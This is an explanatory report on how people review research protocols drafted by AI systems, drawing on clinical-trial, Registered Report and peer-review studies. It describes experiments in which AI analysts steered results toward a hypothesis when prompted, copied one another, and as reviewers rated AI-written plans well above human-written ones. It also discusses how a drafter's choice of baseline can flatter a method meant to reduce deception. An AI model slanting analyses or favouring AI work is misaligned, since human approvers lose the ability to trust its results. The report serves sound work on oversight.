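Gao and Xiao next had AI agents review one another's reports, which left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. An approver who asks several AI systems for a second opinion should therefore be wary of agreement among systems that have seen each other's work.

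They also had AI agents work out alternative analyses for ten published papers. The direction of the main result usually held, but its statistical significance often did not. In one case, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the paper's own definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another. The papers mostly did not mention the choices that could do the most to overturn their conclusions. The exact percentages depend on which alternatives the AI agents judged valid, and the ten papers were not a random sample.

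Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether instructions could push AI analysts towards a particular answer. They ran the analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, and fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. Some prompts were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the analyst to look for ways to support it. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the prompt that pushed hardest for confirmation than under the sceptical prompt.

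An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected about a third of them, including 57% of the runs with the strongest push. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference, so an approver who mentions what she expects to find probably does less harm than one who asks for a study that will find it.

A standard checklist would have missed some of the analysts' decisions. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on AI analysts, about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from the runs fell outside their fixed list of choices. In one example, an unlisted choice shifted the conclusion.

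These experiments show that AI systems can steer a result when someone asks them to, but not that an AI drafter would do so unasked. No human or AI had to approve a protocol before the study ran, so the experiments also don't measure how often an approver would notice a slanted protocol.

### Four protocols for one training method

In an invented example, an AI system drafts a test of a training method meant to make a language model less deceptive. The model gives deceptive answers 20% of the time before the training and 12% after. A well-written prompt, without the training, lowers the rate from 20% to 13%.

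The drafter has to choose a baseline. Comparing with the untuned model shows what the training changed, while comparing with the well-prompted model shows whether the training is worth the trouble. The drafter also has to choose a metric, such as the number of deceptive answers or the number of ten-turn conversations with at least one deceptive answer. The second may be closer to what users care about.

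If turns are independent and a model gives a deceptive answer with probability p on each turn, the share of ten-turn conversations with at least one deceptive answer is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. This is 89% for the untuned model, 72% for the trained model and 75% for the well-prompted one.

| Metric | Baseline | Rate for the baseline | Rate after training | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | Untuned | 20% | 12% | 40% |
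| Per answer | Well prompted | 13% | 12% | 8% |
| Per conversation | Untuned | 89% | 72% | 19% |
| Per conversation | Well prompted | 75% | 72% | 4% |

The trained model behaves identically in all four rows. If the rule is to recommend the method when it cuts deception by at least 10%, the method passes against the untuned baseline and fails against the well-prompted one. If the threshold is 25%, it passes only in the first row.

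How good the method looks also depends on whether the study reports relative cuts or percentage points. Compared with the untuned baseline, the method cuts the deception rate by 8 percentage points when the study counts answers and by 17 when it counts conversations. Counting conversations therefore makes the method look better in percentage points, although it looks worse in relative terms.

Turns in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent. If deceptive answers cluster in a few conversations, fewer conversations contain any deception. At the extreme, where a model is deceptive in every turn of a conversation or in none, the rates per conversation equal the rates per answer. The relative cuts then return to 40% and 8%, so the choice of baseline would still change the headline result by a factor of five.

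The approver sees only one of the table's four protocols, with one baseline and one metric, and she sees it before the study has produced any rates. If it is the protocol in the first row, she may well ask about a prompted baseline, since prompting is an obvious alternative to training. But nothing in the draft would lead her to ask, as with the threshold in the re-post study.

### What locking a protocol leaves open

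Preregistration would stop the researchers in this example from running all four comparisons and reporting only the 40%. It would also have stopped much of the searching by the AI analysts told to find support, because they already had the data. It would not fix a baseline the drafter chose before registration. The teams in the immigration study submitted their plans in advance, and their results still differed in direction. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues expect preregistration and Registered Reports to reduce researcher degrees of freedom, but not to prevent variation between teams.

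A detailed protocol makes a study's result more predictable. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from an earlier study of bias among football referees. The analysts could depart from the method where they saw good reason, but their estimates clustered around the team's original one. In the trading study, the middle half of all the volume estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points. Among agents that had chosen the same measure of volume, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Once someone has fixed the important choices, whoever carries out the study has little influence over the result, so a strict protocol gives more power to its drafter.

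The drafter may also know more than the approver about how each choice would affect the result. Vaccaro wants protocols to disclose their pilot history, partly because researchers could explore widely and then preregister only the version that worked. She notes that trying another version of an experiment on AI models takes seconds and costs pennies. Even Gao and Xiao's much more thorough search for alternatives to a published analysis cost a median of $56 per paper. In the invented example, a drafter could estimate the rates per answer from just three short pilot runs, one for each model, and then calculate the rest of the table. Pilots for a clinical trial cost far more, so a drafter there would usually have to rely on existing data.

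Collecting new data for the main study helps with one part of this problem, chance results in the pilot. Suppose a drafter pilots 20 prompts that make no real difference and tests each at the usual 5% significance level. There is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work, but the effect will probably disappear in the registered study. New data does not remove an advantage that comes from the design. The untuned baseline that makes the training method look good in the pilot will do so again in the main study and in any faithful replication.

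A drafter could choose the flattering baseline without meaning to mislead anyone. Researchers often use pilot results to decide how large a study needs to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 12%, a study needs about 330 answers from each model, but it needs about 17,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 13% and 12%. An AI system asked for an affordable study that is likely to give a clear result would have a respectable reason to choose the untuned baseline, and an approver who checked the calculation would find it correct.

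## What review before data collection changes in human-written protocols

When people review a study's protocol before the study starts, the authors usually change something, from the wording of a definition to the main outcome measure. Most of the records come from medicine, where researchers have counted reviewers' comments and checked how many the authors acted on. These records show what reviewers tend to notice and how often authors take their advice, but they are indirect evidence about AI-written drafts because humans wrote all the protocols.

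### Expert panels for clinical trials

The Gates Foundation, a large charitable funder of clinical trials, set up a group in 2019 to review the protocols of studies it had already decided to fund. In *Scientific review of protocols to enhance informativeness of global health clinical trials*, Burford, Norman and Dolley (2025) classified the advice that the group's panels gave on 52 protocols between 2020 and 2022. A panel typically included a statistician, a clinical pharmacologist and other specialists suited to the study. Many panel members came from outside the foundation.

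The panels made 1,537 recommendations, not counting 73 about matters such as grammar and formatting. The median protocol received 28, and every protocol received at least 13. The reviewers marked 47% of the recommendations as high priority, meaning the trial might not produce a useful answer unless the researchers dealt with the problem before starting.

| Subject | Recommendations | High priority |
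|---|---|---|
| Outcome measures and endpoints | 82 | 48 |
| Data collection | 100 | 42 |
| Analysis of endpoints | 79 | 39 |
| Sample size and power | 58 | 32 |
| Change of trial design | 38 | 30 |
| Controls and comparators | 13 | 8 |

Reviewers made more high-priority recommendations about outcome measures and endpoints than about any other subject. An endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge a treatment, so it corresponds to the metric in other studies. Reviewers made only 13 recommendations under the heading for comparators, the clinical equivalent of baselines, so at least 39 of the 52 protocols received none under that heading. Medical convention may have settled most comparators, or the reviewers may not have thought to question them. In the invented study of training against deception, the baseline was the choice an approver most needed to question.

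The foundation let researchers ignore the advice. Of the 32 teams that had supplied their final protocols by the time of the analysis, 94% had adopted at least one high-priority recommendation. Adopting one is not much, since the median protocol received 11 or 12. The teams adopted 36% of all their recommendations, or about ten changes for a protocol that received the typical 28. Burford and colleagues don't give the adoption rate for high-priority advice alone, so the teams may have made the easy changes and left the important ones.

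Ten changes per protocol is still a lot of influence for reviewers who couldn't require any. But the priority labels are the panels' own predictions, and nobody ran the trials with and without the changes to find out which ones affected the results. The foundation also took part in this study of its own programme.

Burford and colleagues compare their figures with those from an American cancer centre, where the National Cancer Institute requires a scientific review as well as an ethics review. The centre's reviewers requested changes to 54% of investigator-initiated trials and 27% of industry-sponsored trials. Researchers reportedly changed the study design, a category that includes randomisation, endpoints and the analysis plan, in 40% of the investigator-initiated trials. That figure needs caution, because the reviewers had requested design changes in only 35% of those trials. Either the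 two percentages have different denominators or some researchers made changes that nobody had requested.

### Clearer wording or a different method

The Gates Foundation counts combine requests to change the design with requests to explain it. In *A descriptive analysis of the characteristics and the peer review process*, Rombey, Allers and colleagues (2019) separated the two for protocols of systematic reviews, studies that find and combine the existing research on a question. These protocols state, among other things, which databases the authors will search, which studies they will include and how they will combine the results.

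The team took a random sample of 53 protocols from a journal that publishes its reviewers' reports. The reports contained 450 comments on methods:

- **Clarity:** 76% asked the authors to describe or justify their method more fully. The authors did so in 85% of cases.
- **Method:** 24% asked for a different method. The authors made 74% of these changes.

This comes to about two requests per protocol for a different method, and the authors accepted one or two of them. Half of the comments on search strategy asked for a change, compared with 21% of those on outcomes and 16% of those on which studies to include. Reviewers may find it easier to suggest a missing search term than to argue that the authors should measure something else.

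A reviewer's request for clarity can improve the study as well as the wording. If a reviewer asks how the authors will choose between two measures of depression, the authors have to settle a choice the protocol left open, and can no longer make it after they see the data. On a vague protocol, such questions may be the most useful thing a reviewer can contribute.

Requests for more detail are less useful on a draft that is already complete and explicit, and an AI system can supply detail very easily. The approver of the re-post study, for example, needed to ask for a different measure, the kind of comment that reviewers made only a quarter of the time. If AI drafters remove vagueness, the total number of comments may fall sharply even when the approver is just as careful.

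Rombey and colleagues looked only at protocols that the journal published. They therefore missed any that it rejected on reviewers' advice, which may have had the worst methods.

Ethics committees also comment on methods, though they mainly exist to protect participants. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2014) analysed 278 new studies submitted to the ethics committee of a tropical medicine faculty in Thailand. The committee commented on the methodology of more than 90% of the clinical studies and more than 80% of the others. It questioned the scientific merit of the research question in only eight studies, although the form each member filled in included a question about merit.

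The broad "methodology" category included recruitment, specimen collection and data confidentiality, all of which matter for protecting participants. The committee raised statistical analysis in about 15% of studies and study design in about 23%. Approval by such a committee is therefore good evidence that someone considered the participants, but much weaker evidence that someone considered whether the study could answer its question.

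The committee refused only about 2% of clinical studies and 1% of the others, yet it asked for revisions to more than four in five. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers are rubber-stamping protocols, at least when they can ask for changes. It would be more worrying if they could only accept or reject a draft.

### What the evidence on Registered Reports measures

Registered Reports seem to be the best place to study review before data collection, but most research on the format has compared the finished papers with ordinary ones without examining what the reviewers changed.

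Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but it is weak evidence on whether reviewers improved the designs. A journal that has already accepted a study can't reject it for a negative result, and the authors have less reason to search their data for a positive one. Both effects would lower the share of positive results even if the Stage 1 reviewers changed nothing in the protocols. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible explanation.

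Researchers also chose to use the Registered Reports format. Chambers and Tzavella point out that it may attract people who were already careful about reporting bias, or encourage researchers to test riskier hypotheses because they know the journal will publish whatever the result. They also report that only about half of the hypotheses in published Registered Reports come from original studies. Many of the others come from replications, which may be more likely to produce a negative result if researchers choose to repeat findings they doubt.

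Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes how Soderberg, Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to judge directly the quality of 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers came from the same lead authors, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. Each researcher read one paper of each kind, in random order. They rated the question and methods before seeing the results, then the analysis and findings, and finally the paper as a whole.

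The Registered Reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. They scored substantially higher for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but only slightly higher for the novelty of the question. Chambers and Tzavella describe the papers as only "partially-blinded", so some raters may have recognised the format. Raters who were neutral or sceptical about Registered Reports also rated them higher on average, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

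This is better evidence that good methods and the format go together, and including papers by the same lead authors helps to account for differences between researchers. It still doesn't separate the reviewers' influence from the authors' preparation. Researchers who expect specialists to examine a plan may write a better one before review begins, and may also choose the format for their most carefully designed studies. Comparing each protocol's first submission with the version the journal accepted would help to settle this, because it would show what changed during review.

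A randomised trial would deal with the problem of authors choosing the format. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek and colleagues, 2022) proposed one, but no results seem to be available yet. Such a trial would still measure the effect of the whole format, including the promise to publish, unless it had a separate arm for review alone.

Registered Reports Community Feedback collects ratings of the platform on its web page *PCI RR (Peer Community In Registered Reports)*, including 34 responses from authors on whether the reviewers and editor had the right amount of power over the study design. Thirty chose "about the right amount", two chose "too much" and none chose "too little". Four said they felt at least somewhat coerced into invalid or unnecessary changes. Of 36 responses about the number of Stage 1 rounds, 30 reported more than one, so the reviewers usually asked for something.

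These answers suggest that reviewers can influence designs without authors resenting it. They don't show how much influence the reviewers had, because an author could be as content after replacing the main outcome measure as after rewriting two paragraphs. Authors would also struggle to notice that reviewers had too little power, because they would have to see a design flaw that the reviewers couldn't get fixed. The page has too few responses from rejected authors to report their views. All 20 reviewers who answered the same question said they had the right amount of power, but 17 of them were current or former staff of the platform.

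Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the reviews themselves that counts how often Stage 1 reviewers ask for a different hypothesis, metric or baseline and how often the authors agree. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes a systematic search of the psychology literature that covered how reviewers assess Registered Reports, and calls the evidence "limited".

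Some supporters have made strong claims without such counts. Scheel (2020), in *Registered Reports*, writes that a hypothesis upheld in a Registered Report has survived a process "highly potent at finding any flaws with it". This may be true of many reports, but Chambers and Tzavella cite analyses in which many Registered Reports gave too little information to identify the specific hypotheses. Stage 1 reviewers are supposed to catch vague hypotheses, which are easier to spot than a well-described but badly chosen metric.

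### Why some reviews change more than others

The records come from very different kinds of review.

| Setting | Who reviews a protocol | Time | May authors ignore the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Three to eight specialists | Up to 60 working days for 42 of the 52 protocols | Yes |
| Systematic-review protocols | 1.3 reviewers on average | Median of 98 days from submission to acceptance | They can argue, but the journal decides whether to publish |
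| Thai ethics committee | Two or three main reviewers, usually with a full panel | About 30 days to a first response when the panel meets | No, the study needs approval |
| PCI Registered Reports | Usually two or three reviewers and an editor | Several hours for most reviews | They can argue, but acceptance depends on the editor |

Expertise probably explains part of the difference in what reviewers raise. Every protocol in the Gates Foundation's programme received at least one recommendation on statistics and data analysis. The Thai committee also had a statistician on each panel, but raised statistical analysis far less often. The categories don't match exactly, because the Thai figures count sample size separately. The two groups also had different jobs. Including a specialist may matter less than asking them to examine the whole design.

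*Guidance for biostatisticians on their essential contributions to clinical and translational research* describes how people who submit or review protocols often waste a statistician's expertise by thinking the statistician is there only to check the sample size. In the deception example, a statistician limited to that role would have approved the sample size without asking about the baseline.

The power to insist on changes seems to matter too. Researchers who needed the journal to accept their systematic-review protocols made 74% of the requested changes to their methods, while the Gates Foundation's researchers, who were free to decline, adopted 36% of all recommendations. The comparison is rough because the foundation's panels made about three times as many comments per protocol, and trials are harder to alter than systematic reviews. Researchers who refused too many of the journal's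 requests may also have dropped out of the sample. Still, researchers have an obvious reason to accept more changes when publication depends on it.

*Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* compares protocol quality before and after the introduction of a recommended framework for scientific review committees at five American research sites. It reports no difference, but two busy sites supplied more than 70% of the protocols. Those sites already followed most of the framework's main criteria, and their investigators didn't have to respond to the committee's comments. Without those two sites, only 17 protocols remained from each period, too few for a conclusion. The study therefore does not show whether review would have improved the protocols if investigators had been required to respond.

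None of these studies varied the time available, so its effect is harder to judge. Eighteen of the 20 reviewers who answered the Peer Community In Registered Reports survey spent several hours on a Stage 1 review, and the other two spent several days. With two or three reviewers and more than one round, a protocol may take a few working days of expert attention. An approver who reads an AI-written draft alone for twenty minutes is not doing the same review, even if the form she signs has the same questions. But Chambers and Tzavella warn that Stage 1 review typically delays a study by several months, and that researchers can get stuck between a journal and an ethics committee that each want to approve an exact protocol.

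The evidence on reviewers' distance from the author is weaker still. The Gates Foundation used many outside reviewers, partly to reduce conflicts of interest, and they were willing to recommend major changes. But the cancer centre's committee asked for changes to investigator-initiated trials twice as often as to industry trials, although it was closer to the investigators. Industry protocols may already have been through more checks, and a local committee may see little point in asking a company to change a protocol that other hospitals are also using. Neither case shows the effect of distance alone.

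The person who approves an AI-written protocol is often the one who asked for it, as was the case with the chemist in Toronto. She knows what she wants from the study, which should help her notice when a metric doesn't match her purpose. But she may also want the study to start soon, and her question and instructions may have shaped the draft enough that its assumptions feel like her own. An outside specialist would be more likely to question those assumptions but might not know which outcome she cares about.

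### What approved protocols still got wrong

Researchers often change a protocol again after it has passed review. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 published trials paid for by a British public funder. In 90 of them, the researchers changed the methods after the first ethics approval, making 846 changes in all. Of the changes with known dates, 45% came within a year of approval.

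About 41% of the changes clarified the existing plan. Others altered it, for example by adding an outcome measure, relaxing a rule about who could take part or reducing the sample. The researchers gave reasons for only 204 changes. The most common reasons were advice from oversight committees, the COVID-19 pandemic, new or existing clinical guidance, and feedback from the hospitals and clinics running the trial. They attributed 14 changes to errors and nine to incorrect assumptions.

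Mott and colleagues suggest that many ambiguities and practical problems appear only when recruitment starts. For example, nobody may think to ask whether a patient who stopped taking a drug ten days ago is eligible until that patient arrives. Careful reading before approval can't replace using the protocol with real patients, so an approver also needs some control over later amendments. The chemist in Toronto did not formally have that control.

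Amendments also make it harder for outsiders to know which protocol a study followed. The trial registries recorded only a third of the changes to outcomes. Reviewing amendments also takes considerable work. In 2021–22, Britain's Health Research Authority reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments. If an AI drafter can propose amendments as easily as it writes protocols, a person who inspected the first version closely could still approve a very different study through a series of small amendments.

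The 846 changes do not measure how many flaws the reviewers missed. Some amendments responded to the pandemic, which nobody could have planned for in a trial approved in 2017, and others took account of new evidence. The count also omits flaws that nobody noticed. A trial with a misleading outcome measure can recruit on time, follow its protocol exactly and need no amendment.

Other evidence suggests that many weak designs do pass review. Burford and colleagues cite an analysis in which 74% of clinical trials fell short of four basic conditions for producing a useful result. In another sample of 200 trials with a high risk of bias, the analysts judged that better methods had been possible in 96%. These figures come from completed trials, with no record of what each reviewer saw or said, so they can't be used to calculate how often reviewers miss flaws. Measuring that requires an experiment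 in which the researchers already know where the flaws are.

An approver's requests could have more effect when an AI system drafts the protocol, because it can redraft in minutes. A human team may resist a change that means rewriting the analysis, retraining staff or arguing with a colleague, and this may be part of why the Gates Foundation's researchers declined most of the advice they received. With an AI drafter, the approver would get nearly every change she asked for, so her influence would depend mostly on whether she knew what to ask for.

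## Experiments on which flaws reviewers of papers and proposals miss

Experiments with planted errors can show how often reviewers miss flaws. The main ones planted errors in reports of finished trials, but a design error in a trial report would usually have been in the protocol too.

Some flaws are visible in a protocol's text, such as a contradiction between promising to assign patients to treatments at random and letting their doctors choose. Other flaws depend on something the drafter left out, such as the better outcome measure in the re-post study. Someone approving an AI-written protocol needs to catch both kinds, but nearly all the experiments test whether reviewers catch the first kind.

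### Planted errors at a medical journal

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They sent the altered papers to reviewers for *The BMJ*, a general medical journal. The trials dealt with medical records and communication, which are common to all of health care, so that reviewers wouldn't miss errors just for lack of specialist knowledge. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

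Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, later reported how many of the major errors the 607 reviewers found.

| Paper | When reviewers received it | Major errors found, out of nine | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before any training | 2.58 | 29% |
| 2 | Two to three months after some had training | 2.71 | 30% |
| 3 | About six months after the second paper | 3.0 | 33% |

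Individual reviewers varied a lot. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and that the number of major errors each reviewer found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. So a reviewer who found one error was more likely to find others, which suggests that some reviewers were much more skilled or thorough than the rest. A journal with three reviewers has a fair chance of getting a good one, but when a single person approves a protocol, the quality of the review depends on that person's skill and thoroughness.

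Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper, which could explain part of the spread. A letter in Times Higher Education describes such a case from another *BMJ* experiment, in which none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five of eight planted errors. Its writer, who had taken part unknowingly, had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller review.

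Early stopping can't explain all the misses, though. Reviewers who did not reject the papers had no such reason to stop, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors than reviewers who rejected them. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of those who did. Rejection was the most appropriate verdict on the first paper, but only 70% of the reviewers who went on to the next round and 58% of those who dropped out recommended it.

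If a paper has nine fatal flaws, a reviewer who stops after finding three has done enough for a journal, which can reject the paper. Stopping early works less well for an AI-written protocol, because the AI can fix those three flaws within minutes and send back a draft that still contains the other six. The approver then has less reason to be suspicious of it.

Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. Medical reviewers know to look for it and can usually judge it from the description of the methods. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about the study's context as ones that editors should not expect reviewers to catch. Noticing those errors probably takes knowledge from outside the paper, and an approver needs the same kind of knowledge to question a protocol's metric.

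Training made little difference. After the first paper, one group of reviewers received a package to study at home, another attended a full-day workshop, and a control group got neither. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. On the third, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons.

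Home study had a more lasting effect on the reviewers' verdicts. In that group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. They still missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors, so an approver's rejection rate is a poor measure of how much she notices. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that such training may slightly improve error detection.

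These detection rates don't transfer directly to protocols. The reviewers worked without pay on papers far worse than the journal usually sends them. Some looked up the original articles, and either assumed published work must be sound or realised someone had tampered with it and searched harder. An AI-written protocol may contain fewer visible errors than these papers did, but the experiment gives no reason to assume a qualified reader would find most of them.

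### Adding more reviewers

One obvious response is to ask several people. If each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding an error, and the reviewers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reviewer independently has a 2.58/9 (about 29%) chance of catching a given error, at least one of three reviewers would catch it about 64% of the time, and at least one of five would catch it about 82% of the time.

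This calculation treats all nine errors as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors (3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.13).

| | One reviewer | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine errors equally easy | 29% | 64% | 82% | 97% |
| Mixed: the three easy errors | 60% | 94% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
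| Mixed: the six hard errors | 13% | 34% | 50% | 75% |
| Mixed: average over all nine | 29% | 54% | 66% | 83% |

In the mixed case, five reviewers catch about two-thirds of the errors, and almost all the errors they miss are hard ones. Reviewers with the same training may also miss the same errors. If three reviewers all missed the same errors, together they would catch 29% of the total, no more than one reviewer alone.

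People can also miss errors that require no outside knowledge. In 2015, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues had 260 readers, from medical students to professors, look for discrepancies (pairs of statements or results that cannot both be true) in the tables and figures of one published trial report. Together, the readers found 39. The average reader missed 95% of these, according to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, and so found about two. The list of 39 leaves out any discrepancy that all 260 readers missed. Planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows about every one.

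Reviewers are especially likely to all miss an alternative that the draft leaves out, because they all read the same draft. If each of five reviewers has a 2% chance of thinking of a better metric, the chance that at least one of them does is only about 10%. Adding one reviewer who has used the better metric would probably help more than adding four who haven't.

### What reviewers asked for in real trial reports

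Planted errors are artificial, so studies of how reviewers handle ordinary submissions are a useful comparison. In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014) studied 93 trial reports in a group of medical journals that publish every version of a paper along with its reviews. They compared the first and last versions of each report and read the reviewers' requests. A typical paper had two reviewers and two rounds of review.

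Many reports still lacked basic information after review. About 38% did not describe how the researchers had generated the random sequence, 35% did not clearly specify the primary and secondary outcomes, and 34% gave no sample size calculation. The reviewers commented on the outcomes in only 22 of the 93 manuscripts. They commented on the conclusions in 30, which led to toned-down conclusions in 27 reports.

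Some of the reviewers' requests came too late to be useful. In 11 cases a reviewer pointed out a missing sample size calculation or a small sample, and the manuscript did not change. By then, researchers who had run a small trial could no longer recruit more people. Hopewell and colleagues judged 15 requests harmful because they led authors to add unplanned analyses without disclosing in the final papers that the analyses were unplanned. One reviewer asked for a different primary outcome, and the authors replied that this was not the purpose of their study.

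A protocol approver can make all of these requests before the research starts, when the researchers can still enlarge the sample and plan the extra analysis. The study therefore understates what the same reviewers could achieve by reviewing a protocol, but nothing in it suggests that they would have questioned the choice of outcome more often.

Hopewell and colleagues measured whether the reports contained the necessary information and did not judge the clinical side of the trials. A researcher can randomise patients properly but forget to report how, or fully describe a badly chosen outcome. Anyone who knew what a trial report should include could have spotted the omissions by reading the report, yet the reviewers often failed to ask for the missing information.

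### Reminders and a structured tool

A reminder might help reviewers who forget to ask. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. One of them, SPIRIT-PR, is unusually relevant here because it dealt with protocols. SPIRIT is a standard list of what a clinical trial protocol should contain.

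Speich and colleagues ran the experiment at *BMJ Open*, a journal that publishes trial protocols. They randomly assigned 245 submitted protocols to ordinary review or to ordinary review with a reminder. The reminder was an email asking reviewers to check for ten important and often poorly reported SPIRIT items, each briefly explained, and to request any that were missing. The journal later published 178 of the protocols.

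On average, the published protocols in the reminder group adequately reported 46.1% of the ten items, compared with 45.6% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.2 to 6.3 percentage points, so the reminder is unlikely to have added even one item per protocol. In the sister trial, on reports of finished trials, average adequate reporting was 69.3% with the reminder and 66.6% without, a difference also too small to distinguish from chance.

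An item counted only if every part of it was present. Speich and colleagues also scored the 23 parts separately, and the reminder made little difference under either scoring method. When the parts were scored separately, the protocols included 69.8% of them with the reminder and 68.7% without it.

The experiment doesn't show why the reminder failed. The reviewers may have ignored the email, or asked for the missing items without persuading the authors to add them. An AI drafter would be less likely to refuse such requests, so reminders may work better for its approver than they did in the experiment. But the result is still a good reason to doubt that sending her a checklist will be enough to make her use it.

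Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, got better results with COBPeer, a tool that requires an answer to each question. They recruited 119 students, junior researchers and clinicians who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then used COBPeer to assess one trial report. The tool breaks each item into specific points, and the reader records whether the report covers them. It also prompts the reader to look up the trial's registration and check whether the authors have switched the primary outcome.

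Chauvin and colleagues compared the newcomers' answers with comments from the journals' reviewers on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced researchers supplied the correct answers.

| | Newcomers with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Domains judged correctly, out of nine | 6.39 | 5.03 |
| Incomplete items flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched primary outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
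| Unchanged primary outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The comparison favours the tool because the newcomers had a single task, while the journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper and were not asked to check these nine points. A reviewer who noticed a gap but thought it unimportant was counted as having missed it. The contrast between the two studies suggests that people find more gaps when they have to give an answer about each point. It does not show that a tool succeeds where an email fails, because Chauvin and colleagues measured what readers flagged, while Speich and colleagues measured what reached the published protocol.

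The newcomers also raised more false alarms. When the author is human, a false alarm wastes someone's time and may cause an argument, but an AI drafter can respond by adding a sentence. An approver may therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than a journal would, at least until the added sentences make the protocol too long to read.

Outcomes were among the hardest items to assess, even with training and detailed questions. Chauvin and colleagues report that, in the practice exercises, the newcomers gave completely correct answers 92.3% of the time on how the researchers generated the random sequence, but only 34.9% of the time on outcomes. An answer counted as correct only if the newcomer got every point right, so items with more points would have been harder. Still, reviewers of a research protocol have to understand its outcome before they can judge whether it is the right one.

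SPIRIT-PR and COBPeer both measured whether a document contained the required information, so neither tested that further question. An AI system could supply every item on either list and still choose a misleading metric. The exception is the check for switched outcomes, which requires the reader to compare two documents. The usual reviewers noticed 11% of the switches, although the registration was often available to them. Readers using the tool, which told them to make the comparison, noticed 61%.

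### How reviewers rate AI-written plans

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and AI systems rate research plans. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, background and goal, and a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan. Students from outside the specialism gave the same starting material to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models from mid-2025, and each model wrote its own plan. Every plan followed the same template, with at most five steps and a timeline.

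Four senior researchers from the team scored the resulting 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. They judged clarity, the fit between methods and goal, resources, and feasibility. Two newer AI models then scored the plans on the same criteria.

| Reviewer | Average for AI-written plans | Average for human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.51 | 3.52 |
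| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers rated the human-written and AI-written plans almost identically, while the AI reviewers favoured the AI-written plans by almost a full point. Both AI reviewers gave their highest average score to ChatGPT's plans, rather than each favouring plans from its own company's models. The preference for AI-written plans remained when an AI reviewer scored all the plans before guessing who had written them.

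A gap of this size could decide which plans go ahead. If a laboratory let an AI system screen plans and required a score of 4, the average AI-written plan would pass and the average human-written one would fail. Neither would pass if the human reviewers did the scoring. An approver who asks a second AI system whether a draft is good is therefore likely to get a favourable answer. Liu and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health already forbids its reviewers to use generative AI to analyse or critique grant applications.

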